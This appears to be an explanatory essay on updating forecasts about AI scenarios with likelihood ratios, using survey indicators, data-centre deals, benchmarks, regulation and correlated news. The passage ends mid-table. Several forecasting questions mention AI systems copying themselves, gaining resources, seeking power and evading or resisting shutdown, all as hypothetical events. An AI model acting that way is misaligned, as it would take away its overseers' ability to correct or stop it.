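Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these answers, and rankings by colleagues who tried to think like the experts, to choose a shortlist. They added popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold for comparison. In the main survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 experts answered random subsets. The scores below are averages, as a percentage of what an oracle would provide.

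| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
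| By 2070, spending on AI is high while signs of safety are poor | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as intended | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| By 2040, machines match human intelligence (a popular Metaculus question) | 0.1% | 4.2% |

For the superforecasters, the interview questions that resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This comparison favors the interview questions because the same eight superforecasters had helped pick the shortlist from 75 candidates, while the popular questions had not been selected this way and were never meant to serve as indicators. The experts also scored the Metaculus question about human-level intelligence higher than most of the interview questions. Asking people what would change their minds plausibly produces better indicators than asking what interests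 them, but a factor of nine probably overstates the difference.

The rankings within the table are weaker still. None of the differences between questions was statistically significant, and single respondents produced some of the highest scores. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems cutting people off from money and votes, but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Scenarios with this event made up half of that person's extinction risk, so the question scored 25% for them. Its average score for the other seven was about 0.5%.

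Guessing what other people will find informative seems difficult. The researchers included one question that they had drawn at random from the bottom half of the initial rankings. The experts ranked that question, on AI systems autonomously buying goods and services, second among the questions for 2030.

The two groups even disagreed about which direction to update. If no capable and aligned AI exists by 2070, the experts would on average raise their probability of extinction by half. The superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, perhaps because they would take it as a sign that no highly capable AI exists. The same event can therefore have a likelihood ratio above 1 for one forecaster and below 1 for another.

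The experts also expected to learn far more from the later questions. Their average score was 0.6% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for those resolving between 2040 and 2070. The superforecasters' scores showed no clear difference between the two periods. For someone making decisions this decade, an indicator that scores 1% and resolves in 2030 may be more useful than one that scores 15% and resolves in 2070.

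All these scores depend on people predicting their own reactions. McCaslin and colleagues hope to check whether people revise as they expected to once the 2030 questions resolve. There is already a hint that the predictions are unstable. Seven of the superforecasters later gave forecasts for every combination of four of the questions, and by then two of them had roughly quadrupled their overall probability of extinction, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. Months of AI news or the exercise itself may have caused this.

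### What would move the worried and the sceptical

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project between people who disagree. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median began at 25% among the worried participants and 0.1% among the sceptics. Over eight weeks they read, debated and looked for *cruxes*, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The medians finished at 20% and 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

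The table gives each group's median chance that the event happens by 2030, and the question's median score as a percentage of the oracle's value.

| Event | Worried: chance | Worried: score | Sceptical: chance | Sceptical: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk | 20% | 2.4% | 3% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2.0% | 2% | 0% |
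| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1.4% | 1% | 0.9% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 0.4% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0.5% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

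The question about economic growth was one of six worth nothing to the median member of either group, along with those about mandatory government testing of AI systems and the politicisation of AI. Many participants thought that 4% growth would be neither very surprising nor clearly connected to the risk.

Some questions scored zero because of their wording. Both groups cared about whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this scored zero. One worried participant explained that such a demonstration is not very difficult to produce. The question about evaluators finding these abilities in the most advanced models did much better because that would be harder to achieve.

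That question would also narrow the gap between the two sides the most, though only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%. If evaluators find the abilities, the worried participant rises to 30.5% while the sceptic barely moves, so the gap grows from 22.7 points to about 30. If they don't, the worried participant drops to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19. The pair's combined forecast gives the finding a 22% chance, so on average the gap shrinks by about one percentage point, or 5%. Most of the expected narrowing comes from worried participants lowering their forecasts when evaluators don't find the abilities, which again depends on someone counting the lack of a finding as evidence.

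The sceptics' low starting point limits how much they can expect to move. Under the averaging rule, someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The sceptics are still open to evidence. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, a shift of ten decibans, if evaluators found the abilities, but gives that finding only a 1% chance.

Scores like 2% are medians for a whole group. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's own best question, the median score was higher, at 5.3% for the worried and 9.5% for the sceptics. The invented grid contract is about as informative as the best single indicator that many of these participants could find for the end of the century. Several indicators together could move their forecasts further. Nobody knows how much further, because Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants how they would react to combinations of events.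 The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, lists this among the open questions.

Beliefs often shift little in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of surveyed scholars who had taken part in them said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave a complicated answer.

### Events that nobody listed

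The most informative event may be one that nobody thought of. This happened during the collaboration, when six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts years before the questions they were writing would resolve. Three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023.

Ignoring such news because it was not on the list would be a serious mistake. The list disciplines how forecasters read expected events, but an unlisted event still has a likelihood ratio. Forecasters have to estimate that ratio after the event, when it is vivid and they are tempted to fit it to their existing view. They also don't notice when an unlisted event fails to happen. If the queue exemption in the earlier table had not been on the list, its arrival would still have raised the forecast from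 20% to 71%, but nobody would have made the small cut to 18.5% if it had failed to arrive.

Broad indicators can catch some of what a specific list misses. "Some operator commits at least €10 billion to a single EU site by the end of 2028" covers grid contracts, land purchases and deals that nobody has yet imagined. A change of mind among people whose judgment the forecaster trusts is an even broader indicator. Each group's highest-scoring question in the collaboration was of this kind, most likely, Rosenberg and colleagues think, because participants would take such a change as a sign that surprising new information had come to light. This kind of indicator lets a forecaster list an event without knowing what it will be, but a forecaster who has already updated on the same information would count it twice by updating again on the change of mind.

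Other people's lists of indicators help too. A member of McCaslin's team compared the experts' 31 ideas about alignment with the questions already on forecasting sites and found that only two were fully or mostly covered. Language models can also suggest candidates, and in one small contest participants rated a model's questions as more informative than their own.

The forecaster should also keep a list of events that are too unlikely to score well but would require a quick response. The sceptics gave the two deadly AI incidents about a 0.2% chance, so the question had almost no expected value for them, yet they would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if the incidents had happened. Estimating the two chances for such an event takes a few minutes in a quiet week and is much harder to do calmly on the day of the news.

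## Judging how much a single event should count

In May 2027, in the invented example, a chip maker and a data-centre operator announce "a gigawatt-scale AI partnership for Europe". The forecaster is at 20% and has to decide what the announcement is worth. The work has four steps:

1. State exactly what happened.
2. Estimate how likely it was if the scenario will fail.
3. Estimate how likely it was if the scenario will come true.
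4. Count only the part that was not already expected.

The headline is about a preliminary supply contract. The chip maker will sell hardware for 1 gigawatt at one EU site if the two companies later agree on terms. Nobody has paid anything yet, and the operator has no building permit.

The forecaster first estimates how likely such a contract would be if the scenario fails, because it is easy to picture how a contract could lead to a 3-gigawatt site and forget how often companies sign such contracts anyway. Averaged over the ways the scenario could fail, the chance of a contract is 30%. If the scenario will come true, the chance is 60%, since the eventual builder might use its own chips or not sign until 2028. The ratio is 2, the same as for the grid contract, so the forecast rises to 33.3%.

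The forecaster has to estimate that 30% because it can't be looked up. If the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the posterior could be anywhere from 42.9% down to 27.3%, and the forecaster should report that range alongside the 33.3%. Someone who finds 20% and 40% equally plausible should average them, which gives 30% and a ratio of 2. Averaging the two ratios, 3 and 1.5, would give 2.25 and overstate the evidence.

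The table adds two more invented events, each starting from a forecast of 20%.

| Event during 2027 | Chance if the scenario will come true | Chance if not | Ratio | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary supply contract for 1 GW | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Record on a well-known AI benchmark | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 20.9% | 14.3% |
| A grid operator refuses to connect a 1 GW site | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 9.1% | 28.6% |

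A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks for AI systems. Developers set new benchmark records in nearly every plausible future, including those where Europe builds very little, so a single record should change the forecast by less than a percentage point. A whole year without a record should change it much more.

The refusal more than halves the forecast, but only if the forecaster has described it correctly. If the operator can run the site on its own gas turbines, refusals will also be fairly common in futures where a 3-gigawatt site gets built. Raising the probability of a refusal in those futures from 20% to 35% changes the likelihood ratio to 0.7, and the forecast falls to 14.9% instead of 9.1%.

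### What was already expected

The two chances should be the ones the forecaster would have given the day before, using everything known by then. Suppose a newspaper reports in April that the supply contract is nearly settled, and the forecaster raises the chance of a signing from 36% to 90%. If the report matters only because it makes the contract more likely, the forecast should rise at once to 31.3%, which is 90% of 33.3% (the forecast with the contract) plus 10% of 12.5% (the forecast without it). When the companies sign in May, the forecast rises by only two more points, because the ratio of the two chances has fallen from 2 in January to 1.1. If the talks collapse instead, the forecast drops by almost 19 points.

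Two forecasters can therefore read the same news correctly and change their probabilities by different amounts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi made only minor revisions after a November 2026 report that AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic, having already made major ones. Having already updated is a fair reason to move little, but it is also an easy excuse, and only a written forecast can show which it is. The forecaster in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) had written down predictions for the year on 14 January, and so could not deny about a month later that the ones on software engineering already looked much too conservative.

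Expectations should also allow for ordinary variation. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains why its forecast of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%. Two AI models released in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, performed well above expectations, but that alone justified only a small update because some models are bound to be large jumps. The forecast rose after the next models also beat expectations and AI systems completed programming projects that would take people months or years.

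The whole revision changed the odds by a factor of about 2.3. Redwood Research describes it as a substantial change of mind, and it took several months of surprising results of different kinds. A forecaster who changes the odds by a factor of 2 because of a single model release should have a good explanation.

### Contracts

Some announced AI deals shrink sharply before any money is invested. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that this became a $30 billion equity stake in early 2026. The letter was decent evidence that Nvidia would invest in OpenAI, but a poor guide to the amount.

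The construction projects have done better. OpenAI and its partners announced their Stargate data-centre programme in January 2025. Builders had started work on its first campus, in Abilene, Texas, the year before. Kern (2026) writes in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase Project* that Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that six of the eight buildings had been delivered. The research group Epoch AI puts these six at 618 megawatts, about a fifth of what the data-centre scenario requires. It estimates that the last two buildings came online around 1 November, but Oracle has not confirmed this.

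Two Stargate sites announced later in 2025 are further behind. At Stargate Frontier, in Shackelford County, Texas, construction was well underway in October 2026, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The site's power supplier got its permit for a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant only in November, and its previous permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists the New Mexico campus as still under construction in September 2026 and projects its computing power for the end of 2028. These are among the best-known projects in the industry, so they probably overstate how often an announced site gets built.

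Preliminary agreements can also fall through. In August 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to lease up to 650 megawatts at Project Matador, a Texas campus that the developer Fermi is planning. Fermi ended the agreement after the parties missed the deadline for closing the deal, as ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reports. Soon afterwards TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts across several other data centres. Fermi found an unnamed large cloud company that wants 600 megawatts and has committed to pay $200 million in advance, before signing a lease. The failed deal hardly matters to a forecast of total AI computing capacity, but it matters more to a forecast of one site's size. For that forecast, the $200 million commitment is better evidence than the TensorWave agreement was, because few companies would pay that much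 for an option they didn't expect to use.

A binding contract still leaves a lot uncertain. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a planned 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio. Nvidia first considered guaranteeing the whole project, at around $250 billion, but reduced its commitment after investors worried about the risk, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. The guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts and is capped at $105 billion, according to Nvidia's regulatory filing, as described in Avcioglu (2026), *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*. Nvidia would owe money only if OpenAI failed to pay and the developer couldn't recover the guaranteed value by reletting or selling the buildings. The first capacity should open in 2028, and the lease allows OpenAI to terminate early.

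A forecaster should therefore give each stage of a deal its own ratio. The numbers in the next table are invented, and each chance is conditional on the stage above it having happened.

| Stage | Chance if the scenario will come true | Chance if not | Ratio | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary contract | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Binding contract within a year | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 44.4% | 16.7% |
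| First gigawatt running on schedule | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 59.0% | 13.8% |

All three stages together have a likelihood ratio of 5.8. A forecaster who treats the preliminary contract as if the gigawatt were already running will raise the forecast from 20% to 59% in May 2027. If the companies then never sign a binding contract, the forecast has to fall to 16.7%, below the original 20%.

### Benchmark records

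The invented record gave almost no reason to change a forecast about electricity. It could matter more to a scenario in which AI systems can do most office work by 2032, but a forecaster would still need to know what the test measures and whether the test can still measure it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few left that could show its upper limit. The test was close to *saturated*, meaning unable to separate good systems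 from better ones. METR could easily have got an estimate of 12 hours whether progress had sped up or continued at its old pace, so the record was weak evidence of an acceleration.

Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A single model's horizon is therefore much less certain than the overall trend.

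Developers also sometimes optimise for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They can do this without cheating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted both fields, and a computer can check the answers automatically, so both suit reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Records in these fields would be likely even if AI remained poor at most office work, so the chance of a record is high even if the scenario fails.

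Redwood Research had expected AI systems to manage tasks about four times as long as those they manage on METR's test set when the results are easy and cheap to verify. For programming tasks that need few new ideas, the factor turned out to be around 20. On such a task, an AI system can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat for as long as the budget lasts, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the result. Companies can also train on these tasks more easily. An impressive demonstration of this kind is therefore much weaker evidence about work that can't be checked cheaply. Redwood Research still counted it as evidence of faster progress, partly because such tasks had seemed out of reach for now, but noted that AI systems' judgment was improving much more slowly.

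METR has since tried to test judgment directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's updated results on a new set of tasks, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the findings. Time horizons on checkable tasks were still growing exponentially. However, when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, although the models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

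The older tasks were less messy. METR once rated tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences that METR acknowledged, including that the tasks involved no other people or AI agents and that few of them penalized mistakes. But models have also been getting better at ordinary work, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

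The best evidence of this comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used the company's data to estimate that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are 16 minutes long. An estimate based on benchmarks was 33 times as long.

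Part of that gap may come from how METR timed the tasks. Its times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam mentions that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is a factor of about 3, close to the factor of 2 or 3 that Redwood Research saw between METR's tasks and typical tasks at AI companies. The size of the gap is therefore very uncertain, but nobody in this dispute thinks a benchmark horizon can be read directly as a horizon for real work.

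For the office-work scenario, a forecaster might give a new record on checkable programming tasks a 95% chance if the scenario will come true and an 85% chance if it won't, a ratio of 1.1. Few newspapers would report that METR's staff had adopted an evaluation designed by an AI system, but the forecaster might give that event chances of 70% and 35%, a ratio of 2.

### Regulatory actions

Members of the US Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills in a typical two-year term. Only a few hundred become law, though parts of others pass as part of larger bills. Proposals to regulate AI have the same or slightly better odds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) described requirements for independent audits of AI as slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and wrangling in Congress. Meanwhile, outside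 evaluators had only the access that companies chose to give them.

How much a proposal should move the forecast depends on how far it raises the chance that the rule will take effect. The hypothetical EU exemption from the grid queue, for example, had a 2.8% chance of taking effect, and the forecast would move to 71.4% if it did and 18.5% if it did not. If each legislative stage matters only because it changes this chance, the forecast at any stage is the average of 71.4% and 18.5%, weighted by the current chance of each outcome.

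| Latest stage reached | Chance that giant sites really skip the queue | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal | 2.8% | 20.0% |
| Some members of the European Parliament call for it | 5% | 21.2% |
| The European Commission formally proposes it | 30% | 34.4% |
| The EU adopts it | 70% | 55.6% |
| Grid operators let the first giant site through | 100% | 71.4% |

The call from members of parliament would probably get as much attention as the first site's connection, and is worth about a point. The last row is there because adopting the rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will apply it.

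A recent case in Texas shows how much an order and its enforcement can differ. Kern writes that Governor Greg Abbott effectively froze new grid connections for data centres in August 2026, and in September told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for them until an audit was complete. Within days, according to a report that Kern cites, the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas power projects for data centres. The governor's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved. Normal review resumed on 16 November, more than three weeks before the audit reports were due. By Cleanview's count, the state approved about 5 gigawatts of new on-site gas plants for data centres within days.

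A forecaster who treated the September order as a lasting ban would have had to reverse the whole revision by late November. One who asked how often a generally pro-industry governor keeps such a freeze for a year would have made a smaller revision. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has so far only promised the next restriction, a pause on data-centre permits after she takes office on 19 January, and she says she has no power to stop projects that already have permits. Cleanview expects Texas to approve another 4 to 8 gigawatts before she takes office.

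Regulation can also change how much an event should count. Companies have asked to connect 474 gigawatts of large loads to the Texas grid, more than five times its record peak demand, and the chair of the state's utility commission expects that much of this load will never be connected. When an application costs little, companies file one in almost any future, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A 2025 Texas law requires applicants to pay for most of the grid upgrades, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state and prove that they control a site. An application made under those rules is better evidence that the applicant intends to build.

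### Unreliable reports

So far the forecaster has known that the event happened. Suppose instead that a trade newspaper reports the preliminary supply contract, citing unnamed sources. If there is a contract, the newspaper reports it 90% of the time. If there is none, it reports one anyway 20% of the time. The event to evaluate is now the report, which can come about in two ways:

chance of a report if the scenario will come true = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

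chance of a report if not = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5, so the forecast rises to 27.4% instead of 33.3%. Weighting the two forecasts, with and without the contract, by the chance that it exists gives the same answer. Given the report, that chance is 72%, and 72% of the way from 12.5% to 33.3% is 27.4%.

False reports weaken the evidence far more when the event is rare. The queue exemption has a ratio of 10 (10% against 1%), but a report of it from the same newspaper has a ratio of only 1.3, because most such reports would be false. If the newspaper invented exemptions 1% of the time instead of 20%, the ratio would be 5.2. With reporting rates of 90% and 20%, no story in this newspaper can have a ratio above 4.5 (0.9/0.2), however dramatic the event.

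Forecasters can estimate these rates from a source's past stories, but there are rarely many to count. Often it is easier to wait for a better source. The press reported the discussions of Nvidia's $250 billion guarantee in late July 2026, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%. By 17 August anyone could read the final terms in a filing with the US securities regulator, where false statements carry legal penalties. The July story seems to have accurately described a plan that later changed, so a forecaster should treat "the companies are discussing a guarantee" and "the companies have signed one" as different events even when the source is perfectly reliable. If a second newspaper only repeats the first one's story, the forecaster should count the two reports as one event.

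### Selective disclosure

A true report can still mislead if someone chose which facts to publish. Suppose a European operator trying to build a large data hall in under a year has a 60% chance of success at each site if the scenario will come true and a 30% chance if not. If it tried at only one site, a success has a ratio of 2. Now suppose it tried at five sites, the attempts are independent given the scenario's outcome, and it announces one success without mentioning the other attempts. The chance that it would have at least one success to announce is 99% if the scenario will come true and 83% if not, so the ratio is 1.19 and the forecast goes to 22.9%.

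If the operator had disclosed all five attempts, one success and four failures, the forecast should have fallen to 5.1%. The forecaster therefore needs to know how many attempts there were. The same is true when an AI company tests its model on many benchmarks and announces a record on one.

Silence is also evidence, but only when the forecaster knows that the operator had something to disclose. Otherwise it may just mean that nothing happened. Suppose the forecaster knows that the operator made a single attempt, and that it publishes 90% of its successes and 10% of its failures. The chance of silence is then 42% if the scenario will come true and 66% if not, a ratio of 0.64, which lowers the forecast to 13.7%.

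Companies also hold back results for other reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Results worth copying are likely to be impressive, so some of the missing evidence may have been favourable. METR had secured the right to say which findings depended on redacted material, so readers know where evidence is missing.

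A disclosure should count for more when the company would have preferred a different result. OpenAI gains little from publicizing that its agents fail three times out of four at one common kind of coding. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Before the disclosure, a forecaster might have given OpenAI a 10% chance of publishing a success rate that low if its agents were close to replacing researchers, and a 30% chance if they were not. That forecaster should now divide the odds of imminent replacement by three.

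## Combining several events without counting the same evidence twice

By the end of 2027 the forecaster has three pieces of news: the preliminary supply contract, a benchmark record and a grid operator's refusal to connect a 1-gigawatt site. Their likelihood ratios are 2, 1.06 and 0.4. Starting from odds of 0.25, the forecaster multiplies:

0.25 × 2 × 1.06 × 0.4 = 0.212

This is a probability of 17.5%. The order makes no difference, and the good news and bad news nearly cancel.

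The multiplication is valid only if the events are *conditionally independent*, meaning that if we already knew whether the scenario would come true, learning about one event wouldn't change the chance of another. The forecaster has to check this both for the case where the scenario comes true and for the case where it doesn't. In either case, a benchmark record in California probably has no bearing on whether a European grid operator refuses a connection. The supply contract and the refusal are more likely to be related, but the contract is for chips and the refusal is about power, so treating them as independent is a tolerable approximation.

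Conditionally independent events can still be correlated overall, because each is evidence for the same scenario. Suppose a second operator might also sign a contract, with the same 60% chance if the scenario is true and 30% if it is not. Before any news, the forecaster gives this a 36% chance. The first contract makes the scenario more likely, so the chance of the second rises to 40% even if the two are conditionally independent. A rise to 70% would mean that something besides the scenario connects the two contracts.

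### Three articles about one contract

Suppose the forecaster reads three articles about the supply contract and doubles the odds each time. The odds rise from 0.25 to 2, which puts the forecast at 67% when the contract justifies only 33%. Ten articles would put the forecast at 99.6%. This *double counting* gets worse with every report. In a simulation in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), forecasts pooled as if the reports were independent deteriorated rapidly as reports from a single source multiplied.

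Many news articles are near-copies of other articles. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, matched 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because many of the matching articles were missing from their sample. They labelled 150 of the matched pairs and judged 123 to be real copies, including 52 news-agency stories, 40 articles shared between titles with the same owner, 22 syndicated pieces and 8 press releases. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a more recent news archive for testing AI forecasters and discarded about a quarter of 26.3 million articles for repeating another article's title or text.

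Articles with different wording can still come from the same source. The software that Metales and colleagues used found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. The forecaster therefore has to look for the origin of the claim, such as a press release, a filing or an unnamed official.

Independent reporting does help, but only by making it more certain that the contract exists. The trade newspaper in the earlier example reports 90% of real contracts and invents one 20% of the time when there is none. Its story raises the forecast to 27.4%. If a second newspaper with the same record confirms the story through its own investigation, the forecast rises to 31.7%, and a third such confirmation raises it to 32.9%. Further confirmations cannot raise it above 33.3%, the forecast for someone who has seen the signed contract.

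### A second contract

Two real contracts can also overlap as evidence. Suppose a different operator signs a preliminary supply contract in November 2027. The first contract was already a sign that investors were willing to pay for large European sites, which makes a second contract more likely whether or not anyone ever reaches 3 gigawatts. Knowing about the first contract, the forecaster puts the chance of the second at 80% if the scenario will come true and 64% if not. The ratio is 1.25, so the two contracts together give odds of 0.25 × 2 × 1.25 = 0.625, or a probability of 38.5%. Doubling the odds again for the second contract would give 50%, which is too high because it counts part of the evidence twice.

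The general rule is to estimate each event's likelihood ratio given all the events already counted. This always works in principle, but it becomes hard after five or six events. Grouping the events by common cause makes it easier. The forecaster can put contracts and land purchases under "investment", and refusals and permits under "grid", then look mainly for overlap within each group.

A small *Bayesian network* makes the overlap explicit. It is a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events that depend directly on it, and a short list of probabilities for each event. Here one arrow runs from the scenario to "investment boom", and one runs from the boom to each contract. Suppose a boom has a 66% chance if the scenario will come true and 25% if not, and each contract has an 85% chance in a boom and 11% otherwise. These four numbers reproduce, to within a percentage point, the 60%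 and 30% for the first contract and the 80% and 64% for the second.

In this network, contracts are evidence only of a boom, so they can't raise the forecast above the just under 40% it would reach if the boom were certain. A third contract raises the forecast from 38.5% to 39.3%, and a hundred more would add almost nothing. This limit assumes that the contracts are for different sites. Two contracts for the same site would bring that site closer to 3 gigawatts, so the network would need a direct link between the scenario and the contracts.

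Reports and opinions can also partly overlap. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much evidence three agreeing reports provide when each is right 65% of the time. In the table, the reports might be three analysts' predictions that the 3-gigawatt site will be built. The correlation measures how strongly the analysts tend to be right or wrong together, and the last column applies the results to a forecast of 20%.

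| Correlation between the reports | Number of independent reports they are worth | Forecast after all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 61.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 41.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 35.5% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 31.7% |

Even a modest correlation between sources substantially reduces the evidence they provide together. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors of equal variance, an older formula gives the equivalent number of independent sources as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ], where *k* is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, three sources are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more sources can never raise that figure above 3.3.

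The common advice to count each source once is therefore exactly right only when a source's reports are copies of one another. Shao and colleagues gave this instruction to language models that were combining six reports, three from each of two sources. When all six reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability.

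Dependence can even make two events stronger evidence together than they would be if they were independent. Suppose that, if the scenario fails, the most likely reason is that Europe has demand for only one large site. The first contract then makes a second less likely if the scenario fails. If the chance of a second contract after the first is 60% when the scenario will come true and 20% when it won't, the second contract's likelihood ratio is 3. The scenario's probability after both contracts is then 60%, instead of the 50% that independence would imply.

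### The experiment on correlation neglect

*Correlation neglect* means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. Enke and Zimmermann tested for it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), using a setting where everyone knew exactly how the overlap arose. Their subjects, mostly University of Bonn students, had to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate. In one task the true number was 10 and the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75.

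One group saw these four numbers. The other saw computer A's estimate of 12 and three messages from intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer, so this group's numbers were 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The two sets contain the same information, because anyone who knows that A reported 12 can work out that 10.5 is the average of 12 and 9. Averaging the second group's four numbers gives 9.88, with computer A receiving 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

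The intermediaries resemble newspapers that each add their own reporting to the same agency story. Subjects first had to pass a quiz in which they calculated what the intermediaries would report. They then had five minutes for each of ten tasks, and Enke and Zimmermann paid them for accuracy.

The median guess in this task was 8 in the group with independent numbers and 9.1 in the group with overlapping ones. In nine of the ten tasks, the two groups' guesses differed significantly in the direction that correlation neglect predicts. On a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the median subject scored 0.05 with independent numbers and 0.68 with overlapping ones. Most individual scores were close to either 0 or 1, which the median doesn't show. The overlap cost subjects about €2.70 each, almost half of what they would typically earn from accuracy.

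Tripling the payment made subjects take longer but didn't make them more accurate. Feedback didn't help much either. In the online appendix, Enke and Zimmermann describe a version in which 144 people traded assets based on the overlapping messages. They learned the true value after every round and could watch one another's bids, yet their median score was 0.69, and market prices erred in the direction that neglect predicts.

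Several changes did reduce the error:

| Change to the version with overlapping messages | Median score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.68 |
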